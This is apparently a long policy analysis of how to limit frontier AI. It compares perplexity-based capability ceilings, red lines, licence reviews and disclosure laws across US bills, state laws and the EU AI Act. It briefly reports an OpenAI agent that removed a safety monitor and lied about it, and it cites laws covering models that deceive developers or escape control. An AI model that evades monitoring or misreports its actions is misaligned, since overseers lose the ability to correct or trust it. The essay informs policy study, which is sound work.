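Nobody knows the lowest score a model could reach, either. Some of any text is unpredictable even in principle, so log-perplexity is the sum of an unknown floor and the error a better model could remove. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 removes 23% of that avoidable error if the floor is 0.50, but 55% if it is 0.65. Pachocki expects smaller gains to bring larger leaps in intelligence as models get close to the floor. Limits lowered in equal steps would therefore allow bigger and bigger leaps, and whoever set them would have to guess how quickly to shrink the steps.

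The remaining weakness is that nobody worries about a model's ability to predict text. Google DeepMind researchers object that a low score does not show that a model's answers are accurate, but this hardly matters for a ceiling, which rests only on the assumption that models with lower scores can do more. A greater problem is that a score on OpenAI's code does not directly show whether a model could help someone make a pathogen. Pachocki answers that falling perplexity has repeatedly brought abilities nobody planned. Perplexity is therefore a reasonable measure for guarding against unforeseen dangers, though a poor one for dangers people have already identified.

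Kaplan plots loss next to another candidate measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI computes the index from 59 benchmarks, ranging from mathematics to chess puzzles, and gives scores for 264 models. The index measures what models can do after all their training, so it includes the gains from reasoning. However, a developer learns a model's score only once there is a model to test. Epoch can also change the benchmarks, so a law that used an index value would have to specify the version. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but says that a limit based on it would need other measures to make up for its drawbacks.

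### Two plans without a number

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, took up the idea of limits in a statement on OpenAI's website on 30 November. They want "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". They go further than Pachocki's concern about monitoring, arguing that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. The limits could rise as safety techniques improve and as people become more capable. A developer would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. For the first threshold, the main criterion would be whether people can still monitor the model.

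Altman and Brockman call perplexity their closest approximation to a model's IQ and would use it alongside other evaluations. They don't name a score or anyone to enforce one. They complain that OpenAI made a real sacrifice by pausing training and evaluation of its most capable models in September without knowing whether its competitors followed comparable standards. This is a good argument for common rules, but also against relying on voluntary ones, since a company that keeps its promise has no assurance that the others will. Competitors who agree to hold back their products may also face antitrust problems.

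Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), an essay from September, that developers should slow the growth of capabilities so that work on preventing risks can keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published a few hours before the OpenAI statement, he sets out five principles for the law he wants on frontier AI. The first four are risk assessments, mandatory testing and audits, outside evaluators embedded in the companies, and a waiting period before a new model may help build its successor.

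According to the Spanish-language news site Diario TI, Amodei's fifth principle, on the pace of progress, is that regulators should block the training or deployment of models above certain capability thresholds unless safety has improved to match. He prefers this to a cap on compute. A qualified agency would set the thresholds, and he suggests CAISSI, which already works with Anthropic on testing. He gives no values for the thresholds, but he welcomes OpenAI's perplexity metric as a step towards a common measure.

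The two companies seem to disagree about whether good enough safeguards can make any level of capability acceptable. Amodei writes that the risks depend heavily on developers' choices, and that the right choices can make them very small. In a post on the essay, thezvi complains that Amodei asserts this without really arguing for it. Altman and Brockman think that alignment might succeed completely and still not be enough. If they are right, capability itself should be limited, at least until people can follow what the models are doing, whereas if Amodei is right, limits are needed only where safety has fallen behind.

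Without numbers, no one can tell whether either plan would stop any model now in training. thezvi makes this complaint about Anthropic, which prefers capability evaluations to perplexity but had not named a specific alternative when he wrote.

Checking a limit on capability is also harder than checking one on compute. Amodei's September essay offered the SALT agreements, which capped American and Soviet missiles, as a model for a speed limit on AI that improves itself. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* replies that satellites can count missiles, but a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one answering questions about recipes. Inspectors inside the building could probably tell training from ordinary use, as Scher and colleagues argue, but they wouldn't know how capable the model was becoming unless someone examined it.

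Amodei's embedded evaluators could do this, since he wants them to have roughly the access an employee has. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised such access, but thezvi reports that neither is providing all of it, partly because they want to protect their intellectual property. Rival governments would presumably be even more guarded. A capability limit therefore looks more practical among companies under one government than between the United States and China. A compute ceiling, however, can work to some extent between countries that don't trust each other.

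### Bans on named abilities

Another approach is to list particular things that AI must not be able to do, or that people must not do with it, instead of using a general score. In September 2025, more than 200 scientists, politicians and other public figures signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which asked governments to reach an international agreement on such prohibitions by the end of 2026. The organisers' examples included giving AI control of nuclear weapons, which is a use, and building systems that can copy themselves without human permission, which is an ability. Amodei's plan for cooperation with China also starts with a specific ban. According to The New Indian Express, the lowest of its four levels is a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons and the highest is a full pause.

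A red line has an obvious connection to harm, which perplexity lacks. A government can explain to voters why no company should build an AI that spreads by itself, without having to defend a cutoff of 0.70 rather than 0.72. Red lines also leave developers free to improve models in harmless ways, at least in principle.

In practice, harmful abilities are hard to separate from useful ones. A model that finds weaknesses in software can help an attacker exploit them or an engineer repair them, and OpenAI counts defence against cyberattacks among the benefits of building smarter AI. Most dangerous abilities are also a matter of degree. Nearly any chatbot can explain some biology, so a ban still has to set a threshold for how much help is too much.

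It is also unclear whether safeguards should count when deciding if a model is over the ceiling. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, which leaves the ability in place but makes it harder to use. A ban on the ability itself would forbid such a model even if the refusals worked. Amodei thinks that whether an AI can be misused for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on the developer's safeguards, so he would presumably allow the model. The stricter ban makes more sense for models that people can download, since users can often undo this training.

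A list also can't include abilities that nobody has thought of, such as any that might appear between 0.68 and 0.70. A government could reasonably combine the two approaches, with red lines for known dangers and a general limit for the rest, so that each partly makes up for the other's weaknesses.

### Ceiling or licence

A red line is a ceiling if it applies regardless of safeguards. The November proposals are harder to classify because they all let developers continue once something has improved. Whether such a limit is a ceiling or a licence depends on whose evidence can lift it.

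Pachocki would have developers wait until "our ability to understand and monitor AI behavior" reaches the milestone. If "our" means the whole field, no company can lift the limit alone, so it is a ceiling, although a temporary one. In Kaplan's summary of the same proposal, each laboratory would adopt the limits and wait until its own ability had reached the milestone. A company with unusually good monitoring could then go ahead on its own judgment, in effect licensing itself. This version rewards investment in monitoring, but it also lets the most optimistic company decide that it has done enough.

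Altman and Brockman's second principle is closer to a licence, because a developer has to demonstrate that its safeguards are sufficient. They concede that interpreting the standards will take judgment, but they don't say whose. Amodei assigns that judgment to a regulator. The agency he proposes would set a capability threshold, and exceeding it would trigger a licence review, in which a regulator decides whether safety has kept up with the model. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* likewise reports that he wants regulators to be able to stop the training or deployment of any model that fails safety requirements.

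The more precisely the rules state the condition beforehand, the less the regulator would have to decide at this review. If a new monitor had to catch 99 out of 100 planted acts of sabotage, the regulator would mostly be checking a result. If the rules required "sufficient safeguards", the regulator would have to decide what counts as sufficient for each model.

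## The case for judging each model in a licence review

People who favour licence reviews see the main reason to wait as evidence: by the time a regulator has to decide whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, there is some evidence about that model. Before training, a developer has only plans and forecasts. After training, it can test whether the model can break into computer networks, and whether it refuses when a stranger asks it to. After a few months of internal use, it also has records of what the model did on real work. A judgment based on this evidence should be more accurate than an earlier one based on forecasts.

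The benefit of judging each model is clearest for harmless ones. For example, a reviewer could have approved DeepSeek-R1, which the MIRI team's ceiling would have ruled out. A licence system also needs a numerical threshold, because the law has to say which developers must apply, but setting that threshold badly does less damage than setting a ceiling badly. If the threshold is too low, some developers of harmless models have to file paperwork and wait, whereas a ceiling that is too low stops them from building the models at all.

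The choice between a ceiling and a licence review depends on how much harm a dangerous model would do and how reliably tests can catch it. As a made-up example, suppose developers plan 20 models above some level of compute, and one of them is dangerous. A ceiling at that level stops all 20. A review that catches 90% of dangerous models and wrongly refuses 10% of harmless ones would stop, on average, about two of the 19 harmless models, with a one in ten chance of letting the dangerous one through. The ceiling removes that chance but stops about 17 more harmless models, so it is the better policy only if releasing the dangerous model would do more than about 170 times as much harm as stopping a harmless one. If the tests catch only half of all dangerous models, that threshold drops to about 34 times. Someone who thinks a dangerous model could cause human extinction will choose the ceiling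 in both cases, while someone who mainly expects expensive cyberattacks probably won't.

Scher and colleagues object that no regulator can tell whether a superhuman system will behave as intended. A supporter of licensing can agree and reply that the regulator should therefore refuse a licence. If the developer has to prove that its model is safe and nobody knows how to do that, no superhuman model gets a licence until somebody can. On this view, a strict licence review forbids everything the ceiling is meant to forbid, and nobody has to guess at what level of capability models become dangerous. This is a good reply, but it assumes that reviewers will refuse when they should and that models will do no harm before review.

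If a model could do damage during training, the regulator has to decide before training starts, when there is no model to test. That makes the argument from better knowledge much weaker. The regulator would still have more information than a legislature had years before, because it would have the developer's actual plans and the record of the previous generation of models.

### Where the proposal came from

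In May 2023, Sam Altman told a US Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI work above a certain scale of capabilities and be able to take the licence away. At the same hearing, Gary Marcus, a psychologist and critic of the AI industry, asked for a regulator like the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell a new medicine in the United States.

Two months later, 24 researchers from universities, think tanks and companies, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, published a much fuller case for regulation, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023). They give three reasons why frontier models are hard to regulate. Dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, and developers may not notice them. Developers can't reliably prevent people from misusing a model once it is in wide use. And models spread quickly, which lets people get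 around the safeguards. The researchers conclude that governments have to intervene during development, at release and afterwards.

Licensing is only one of the options they propose. They want agreed safety standards first, along with registration and reporting so that regulators can see what developers are doing. To enforce the standards, they suggest either an authority that can punish violations or a licence for deployment and perhaps for development. They worry about stifling innovation, and they present the scheme as a contribution to discussion.

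That September, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, released a short framework for a law. It called for an independent oversight body to license sophisticated general-purpose models such as GPT-4, with the power to audit the companies that applied. The senators later introduced a narrower bill that would have the Department of Energy test AI systems. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that the tests would cover systems trained with more than 10^26 operations and look for signs of scheming, loss of control and threats to infrastructure.

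The law professors Gianclaudio Malgieri and Frank Pasquale made the legal argument most fully in *Licensing High-Risk Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They are less concerned with catastrophes than with AI that discriminates, manipulates people or gets facts about them wrong. Regulators mostly respond to such harms afterwards, when victims have little hope of compensation. Malgieri and Pasquale would instead require companies in high-risk fields to show, before using a system, that it is secure, accurate, non-discriminatory, suitable for its purpose and open to correction. This requirement matters just as much for frontier models, because it would keep a model out of use when the evidence is inconclusive.

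### A licence review from application to withdrawal

The proposals differ in detail, but most of them would produce a procedure roughly like the following.

A trigger threshold, such as ControlAI's 10^25 FLOP, determines which developers must apply for a licence. A developer above it might need permission before pretraining, internal use and release, though few proposals include all three.

At the first point the developer can file only its plans, including the expected compute, forecasts from smaller runs, and how it will stop thieves from copying the weights. Before internal use, it can add the first capability evaluations and explain how it will monitor the model. The application for release is the fullest. Anderljung and colleagues propose that developers assess what harm the model could do and how well they can control it, and bring in outside experts to check. The developer would also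 file a safety case based on this evidence.

The closest existing precedent is the file that a drug company sends to the FDA. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, explain that the regulator follows the trials on roughly the same schedule as the company, so it doesn't rely on a summary the company writes at the end. They also note that the main cost of this kind of regulation is the testing, not the agency's decision. A licence might therefore add fairly little expense for an AI developer that already tests thoroughly, but the delay could matter a lot in a field where a rival may release a better model within weeks.

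In a true licence system, the burden of proof is on the applicant, so a developer can't release a model if the tests are inconclusive or the agency hasn't finished its review. If the government instead has to prove danger before it can act, the release goes ahead when the tests are inconclusive.

The agency also needs a standard to apply to the evidence. It could set an absolute limit on risk, as nuclear regulators do, or ask whether the model's benefits outweigh its risks. The second standard is more flexible, but it is hard to apply to a general-purpose model because the agency would have to add up the benefits and risks of everything millions of people might do with it.

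A licence review can attach conditions to a model's release as well as approve or refuse it. Anderljung and colleagues describe a range from unrestricted release to no release, and expect that release with safeguards will often be the right answer. Suppose a model can break into an ordinary company's network unaided. The agency could license it only for vetted security firms, or for everybody once further training had taught it to refuse such requests. A fixed ceiling allows neither option, which is a large part of the case for a review.

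A licence can also change after the model is in use. If someone discovered a new ability, or a new way to get more out of the model, the developer would repeat the risk assessment and adjust the safeguards. The agency could suspend or revoke the licence if the developer broke its conditions or the risk turned out to be too high. Revocation does very little once the developer has published the weights, so an application to publish them needs stronger evidence at the start.

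### Why approval works for drugs

Carpenter, a political scientist who has also written a history of the FDA, and Ezell examine whether the comparison holds. They define approval regulation as compulsory testing combined with a veto, meaning that the regulator makes a company run tests and uses the results to decide whether it may go on to the next stage. Many laws contain only half of this. For example, the revoked US executive order of 2023 required developers to report certain test results but gave no one the authority to decide whether a model could proceed.

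Because the regulator sets a higher bar for release than the company would, the company tests more and follows the regulator's methods more closely. A drug company also has a strong reason to stay on good terms with the agency, because it earns most from its newest products and will need approval for the next one. This incentive might be stronger in AI, where the leading companies replace their models every few months.

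Drug approval works under conditions that people rarely notice. The regulator knows what it is approving, because a molecule stays the same after the decision. It also knows which companies are developing drugs, partly because they file for patents. Clinical trials are hard to hide because they involve hospitals, statisticians and a registered drug, and secret medicines are hard to sell when insurers pay only for products on approved lists. Most of the things that can go wrong are familiar. For example, doctors have studied liver damage from drugs for decades and know how to measure it, how often it occurs and what it leads to.

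Regulators can use statistics when a harm is familiar. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none develops liver failure, the regulator can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about one in 1,000. The calculation works because the patients are comparable and everyone agrees on what counts as liver failure.

Carpenter and Ezell find most of these conditions missing or uncertain for frontier AI. After a model is approved, customers can train it further or connect it to new tools, and either may change the risk. It isn't clear how large a change must be to count as a new model that needs its own approval. These changes also make it hard to pool evidence, because an incident with one version may reveal little about another.

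An unreleased AI model is also more dangerous than an unreleased drug. Few people would want to steal a drug that failed its trials, but an unreleased model can be stolen and used. Carpenter and Ezell therefore raise the possibility of requiring approval before large training runs, for some later modifications, or for operating the data centres.

Measuring the risk is harder still. The economist Frank Knight distinguished cases in which people can list the possible outcomes and their probabilities from cases in which they can list only the outcomes. Carpenter and Ezell think that with AI, regulators may not be able to list even the outcomes. Developers look for problems through red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, but testers tend to try what they have already imagined. Banking regulators' stress tests before 2008 similarly left out a fall in house prices as severe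 as the one that came.

Regulators also can't see much of what AI developers do. In banking, by contrast, US government agencies employed more than 60,000 examiners in 2022, and the largest banks file hundreds of figures every quarter. Even with drugs, supervision weakens after approval. One study found that companies whose drugs the FDA approved in 2008 had completed 26 of the 85 further studies they had promised five years later. Any AI licence that depends on conditions risks the same problem, because a developer has much less reason to cooperate once it has permission.

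Enforcement looks more promising because, as with a compute ceiling, developers need huge numbers of chips, which makes an unreported training run harder to hide. A country could still undermine the system by inviting developers to escape the rules.

Carpenter and Ezell conclude that the conditions for an effective approval system may not exist yet. They consider the two most serious obstacles to be the difficulty of enforcing rules on testing and development, and the lack of established signs of catastrophic risk that could serve the same purpose for AI as large trials and known side effects do for drugs. They say neither obstacle proves such a system impossible.

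The FDA didn't start with these advantages either. Under a 1906 law, the federal government could inspect and remove most medicines only after they went on sale. Review before sale began in the 1930s, after a crisis and advances in pharmacology, and companies didn't have to prove that their drugs worked until 1962. Lighter rules can therefore produce the knowledge that a stricter system needs. Europe began with weaker standards and moved towards the American ones, so competition between countries didn't ruin the system.

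This history supports adopting licensing eventually more than it supports adopting it now. Carpenter and Ezell also acknowledge that learning from experience works only if the early accidents are survivable. The FDA had about three decades between its first law and its first general veto, and bad medicines in that time killed people without endangering the country. The MIRI team argues for acting before there is any evidence because the first serious AI accident may be one that nobody can undo, and the lesson would then come too late.

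### What the American drafts would allow

Members of Congress wrote rival drafts of a federal AI law in 2026, as did one of the companies it would regulate. Nearly all the drafts include some power to block a model. That power can be a prior approval, where the developer may not release the model until the authority agrees, or an emergency power, where the developer may go ahead unless the authority finds a danger and acts in time.

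President Trump's executive order includes neither a fixed ceiling nor a licence review. He signed it a few days before 4 June 2026, according to the CQ Roll Call reporter Allison Mollenkamp, and it set up voluntary reviews of new frontier models by federal agencies. The order lets developers decline a review, but declining may be harder in practice, as the US government showed the same month when it used export controls to suspend two of Anthropic's models.

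The most detailed text is the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925), which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026. It would apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning. The Commerce Department could raise this threshold but not lower it.

Under the bill, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without a current statement on file with the department. This requirement resembles a licence, but the statement gives only the company's name, addresses, owners and contacts, and the bill sets out no grounds on which the department could reject it. The developer writes and publishes its own safety framework, within minimum requirements that the department sets, and decides for itself whether to release each model. It must publish a report on the model by the day of release.

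The bill does require licences for auditors. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire a licensed "independent verification organization". This auditor would report at least every six months on whether the developer was keeping catastrophic risk to an acceptable level in both its products and its internal use of models. The bill counts risk as acceptable if safeguards ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks, given the likelihood and size of both.

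A licensing agency might apply the same test before release. But under this bill, a model that fails the test can stay on the market. The developer has to tell the auditor and the department what it has done, or intends to do, about each recommended correction. The department could write rules requiring some corrections, but it can stop a model only if the Secretary of Commerce finds an "imminent catastrophic risk". This means a present or impending danger that the model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as an attack with a biological or nuclear weapon, or a model escaping its developer's control.

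If an auditor sees such a danger, it has 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary, who can then suspend the model's development, internal use or release. The order would work as follows:

1. The Secretary issues a provisional order on a preliminary view of the evidence. The developer normally gets a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too close.
2. The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing. The Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request, and has to show that adequate evidence supports the order.
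3. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. Before then, the Secretary can replace it with a final order that lasts 90 days.
4. Each renewal, for up to another 90 days, needs a new finding based on the facts at that time.

A developer that ignored an order would face fines of up to $10 million a day. The Secretary could act quickly, because courts could review a provisional order only on constitutional grounds until a final one replaced it. The order would also cover fine-tuned versions of the model and later models trained largely on its output, which partly solves Carpenter and Ezell's problem of defining the product. But the burden of proof would stay with the government. The Secretary would have to show every 90 days that the model was still about to cause a disaster, whereas a licence holder has to keep showing that its model is safe.

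Anthropic's draft, which became public in October, does not go as far. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* gives the same figures of 50 people and $1 billion, but a shorter list of causes: a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or a model evading its developer's controls. Registered evaluators would also have 72 hours to report an imminent risk. The main difference, reported in Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*, is that Commerce officials could not suspend a model themselves and would have to ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to do so.

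A judge can act within hours in an emergency, so the delay might be small. It would be harder to persuade a judge, who probably has no training in AI, that a disaster is imminent when none has happened before. In return, developers would be protected from officials who abuse the power, which Anthropic has some reason to want. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft reasonable but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. The draft is also weaker than the plan Amodei published six weeks later, which would let regulators act before harm was imminent.

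Three senators, the Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, worked on another draft. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that it would require products to be designed with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks and let the government block the release of certain models judged unsafe. A company could challenge the decision in federal court. "Unsafe" could be a much lower bar than an imminent disaster, but the negotiators had not settled how much power the government would have. The talks had stalled by the end of September, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

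None of these four designs requires approval before release. The first bill of the year that clearly does is the MONITOR Act, which came from the Democratic senator Adam Schiff in early December. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), it would create a full licensing system for advanced models and in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. This suggests that the voluntary reviews already work somewhat like approvals.

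| Design | Stage | Who can stop a model | On what grounds | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June executive order | new models | nobody, as reviews are voluntary | none | release goes ahead |
| Anthropic's draft | release or use | a federal judge, at Commerce's request | imminent risk to more than 50 people or of more than $1 billion in damage | release goes ahead |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | development, internal use or release | the Secretary of Commerce, with court review later | imminent catastrophic risk, with similar figures | release goes ahead |
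| Senate draft | release | the government, with a right to go to court | model judged unsafe | release apparently goes ahead |
| MONITOR Act | release | a new regulator in the Commerce Department | approval not granted | model stays unreleased |

The last column matters most when the evidence is unclear. Suppose evaluators think there is a 10% chance that a new model could help an amateur make a pathogen, and they need another two months to find out. Under the MONITOR Act, the developer would wait. Under the FRONTIER Act or Anthropic's draft, the government would have to argue that a 10% chance of a dangerous ability is an imminent risk of mass death, and it could easily lose.

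### After the November elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). In an exit poll cited in Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice.

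The drafts became stricter within weeks. Hashim and colleagues count three serious bills by 4 December: Schiff's, a revised FRONTIER Act from Trahan, and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act from two Democrats and a Republican in the House. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department to run evaluations and would let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, whereas the July version of the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft both would. The revised FRONTIER Act is still the least prescriptive.

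A licensing law remains unlikely before 2029. Most Senate bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster, so the Democrats would have to win over at least four Republicans. Trump, who prefers what he calls self-policing, could then veto the bill. Congress would need two-thirds of each house to override him. Even if every Democrat voted in favour, that would take about 11 Republican senators and 31 Republican representatives. Some Democrats might vote against it, because National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* reports that the party disagrees about licensing. Some would prefer a federal charter like a bank's, which would authorise the company rather than each model.

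According to the same article, the 60-vote rule is likely to favour bipartisan bills such as the FRONTIER Act, so an emergency power looks more likely than a licence. Passing an emergency power first would resemble the way American drug law developed. The audits and incident reports could supply some of the records that Carpenter and Ezell found missing, and a later Congress could use them to write a licensing standard. The White House has already told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December, although the accord they signed in September is voluntary.

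Maria Cantwell, the Democrat who is likely to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, has proposed an intermediate approach, with enforceable federal safety standards and an independent audit of each model before release. The audits would give a regulator evidence at the right time, but they would amount to prior approval only if a model that failed could not be released.

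## The case for neither: reporting duties and liability without prior approval

While Congress argues over who might block a model, the European Union and three American states have already passed laws on frontier AI, and none of these laws requires a developer to get approval before release. A developer that crosses a compute threshold has to write safety documents and report accidents, and in Europe it also has to test the model and reduce its risks, but the developer decides whether to release the model. Many people think the law should require about this much and leave it to the courts to make developers pay for any harm. Others think even the reporting duties go too far. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, lists New York's law among the ten worst state AI policies.

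### What the laws require

The EU's AI Act has the lowest threshold, 10^25 FLOP, and gives officials the most power. As Heim and Koessler summarise it, the developer of a model above the threshold must evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and secure the model and the hardware it runs on. These duties began in August 2025. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce them: it can demand documents, test a model itself and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

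Article 93 of the Act also lets the Commission ask a developer to reduce a risk, restrict access to a model, or withdraw it from the European market. These are formally requests, but the Commission can fine a developer that refuses one. European officials can therefore stop the sale of a model, although it stays on the market until they act. This power resembles the emergency powers in the American federal bills, except that the Commission doesn't have to show that a disaster is imminent.

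The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) is mainly a disclosure law. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning, and places its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must publish a framework that explains how they identify dangerous capabilities, what safeguards they apply, and how they decide whether to release a model or use it extensively in-house. By the day of release, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments. Roughly every three months, they must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the risks from internal use.

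Every frontier developer in California, large or small, must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The definition includes a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if it does so outside a test designed to provoke this and the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The OpenAI agent that removed a safety monitor and lied about it might count, depending on the circumstances and how much risk the episode revealed.

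California's law lets developers set their own standards and gives nobody the power to stop a model. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee observed that an earlier draft prescribed no particular standards for safety plans, and the final text takes the same approach. Once a large developer has published its framework, it must follow it, or the attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation. This gives developers a reason to promise little. Each fine is also small, at most 0.2% of a year's revenue for any company that must publish a framework.

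New York's legislature at first wanted a stricter law. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act, would have forbidden large developers to deploy a model if doing so created "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". It defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The attorney general could have asked a court for an injunction and for fines of up to $10 million, or $30 million for a repeat violation. Developers would not have needed prior approval, but a court could have stopped a dangerous model before it hurt anybody.

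Governor Kathy Hochul approved the bill in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it. According to IAPP's *The new frontier*, the amendment, which became law in March 2026, brought New York into line with California. The replacement text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), takes effect on 1 January 2027. It drops the ban and the injunctions and cuts the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million, but keeps the 72-hour deadline for developers to report an incident.

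Under the new text, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement on file. This resembles a licence, but the statement gives only basic details of the company, like the one in the July version of the federal FRONTIER Act. A developer that fails to file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day.

Illinois added outside audits when its governor signed SB 315 in July 2026. Dunne (2026) notes in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* that no other American jurisdiction requires them. The yearly audits will start no earlier than 1 January 2028, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. Under the text that the state Senate passed, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor checks whether a large developer has substantially complied with the rules on frameworks, not whether its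 models are safe, so a company with a weak framework could pass. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but the payment can't depend on the result, and the developer must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days.

| Law | Trigger | Main duties above it | Power to stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | testing, risk reduction, incident reports, security | the Commission can request restriction or withdrawal, backed by fines |
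| California SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP | published framework and risk summaries, incident reports within 15 days | none |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | 10^26 FLOP | as in California, but incident reports within 72 hours and a disclosure statement | none |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 FLOP | as in New York, plus a yearly audit | a bad audit does not stop a model |

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus around published safety frameworks, with similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. Supporters of this approach usually argue that AI changes too fast for detailed rules. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point" for that reason, a phrase that leaves room for stricter rules later.

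### What a compute threshold is good for

Most of these laws use compute roughly as Heim and Koessler recommend, to pick out the few models worth examining. Compute suits this purpose because it is known early, a cloud provider can confirm it without seeing trade secrets, and a developer who uses less of it to avoid the rules will generally get a weaker model. Models that use more compute also cost more to develop, so the duties fall mostly on companies that can afford them.

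Compute is too crude a measure to settle whether a model is acceptable. Koessler and colleagues therefore treat limits on dangerous capabilities, but not compute thresholds, as what risk managers call "risk acceptance criteria", the conditions under which an organisation will accept a risk.

None of this is an argument against licensing, so opponents of prior approval need separate arguments. Koessler and colleagues want capability thresholds to determine whether a developer needs more safeguards before a risky step "may go ahead", and a licensing agency could apply that rule. They also think regulators are ultimately the most legitimate judges of how much risk is acceptable. Someone who accepts compute as a filter can still want a regulator to approve each model the filter catches, as ControlAI does.

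### Objections to prior approval

Castro makes several arguments against prior approval in *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, a 2026 article for the Center for Data Innovation, a technology think tank. He was responding to Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, who had said the administration was considering requiring advanced AI to be "proven safe" before release, as drugs are.

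The most practical objection to prior approval is delay. Castro notes that developers often build models in months, while the Federal Aviation Administration takes five to nine years to review a new aircraft. If a company releases a model every four months, a one-month review takes up a quarter of the time before the next model is ready, which is a burden but bearable. After a one-year review, three newer models would be waiting. Aircraft are an extreme comparison, and an AI agency could work to a deadline, but a deadline only helps if the agency can finish its tests in time.

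Castro also objects that models aren't like drugs. He regards them as information products, closer to software or publishing, and American law has long barred the government from requiring advance approval of speech, instead punishing defamation and fraud afterwards. Even the narrow rule that former national security officials must submit their books for review has led to years of disputes. His comparison fits a model that writes essays better than an agent that can break into other people's computers. A regulator could test for hacking ability without judging what the model says about politics. However, a regulator with the power to delay a release could still use it to pressure the company about something else.

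Londoño's main concern in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* (2026), an article for the libertarian Cato Institute, is political misuse of this kind. He expects an AI agency to punish companies that are out of favour, just as he says the FDA has sometimes imposed extra reviews on drugs for political reasons. For evidence from AI, he cites the voluntary reviews that began in June 2026. After Anthropic expanded access to its Fable and Mythos models, the White House used export controls to bar foreign nationals from using them, including those living in the United States. Anthropic said the order was so complicated to enforce that it had to shut the models down for everyone.

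Fable came back weeks later with new restrictions, after private talks with the White House. Londoño complains that the government relied on verbal evidence and that the public learned of the allegations from the press. Outsiders do not know what made the model too dangerous to release or what later made it safe enough. OpenAI also delayed GPT-5.6, reportedly because the White House asked it to.

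Londoño concludes that these informal reviews may be worse than a licensing law. An agency like the FDA at least has to decide on technical grounds, give public reasons and allow appeals, under powers that Congress has defined. He still thinks licensing is a bad way to govern AI, and wants Congress to pass a law that covers only significant risks and clearly limits regulators. But his example weakens the case for having no approval at all, because US officials stopped two models without a licensing law, using a power that nobody had expected them to use. If governments will improvise when a model frightens them, rejecting formal review may in practice leave developers facing informal reviews like these.

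Prior approval might also protect the largest companies from competition. Londoño warns of regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it oversees, and Castro expects companies to put more effort into their standing with regulators and less into technical merit. The cost of applying could also favour the largest companies. If an application cost $20 million to prepare, it would take 4% of annual revenue at a company with $500 million in revenue, but 0.1% at one with $20 billion. A high trigger threshold would exempt small developers but would not help the competitors the leaders have most reason to fear, which are medium-sized companies trying to catch up.

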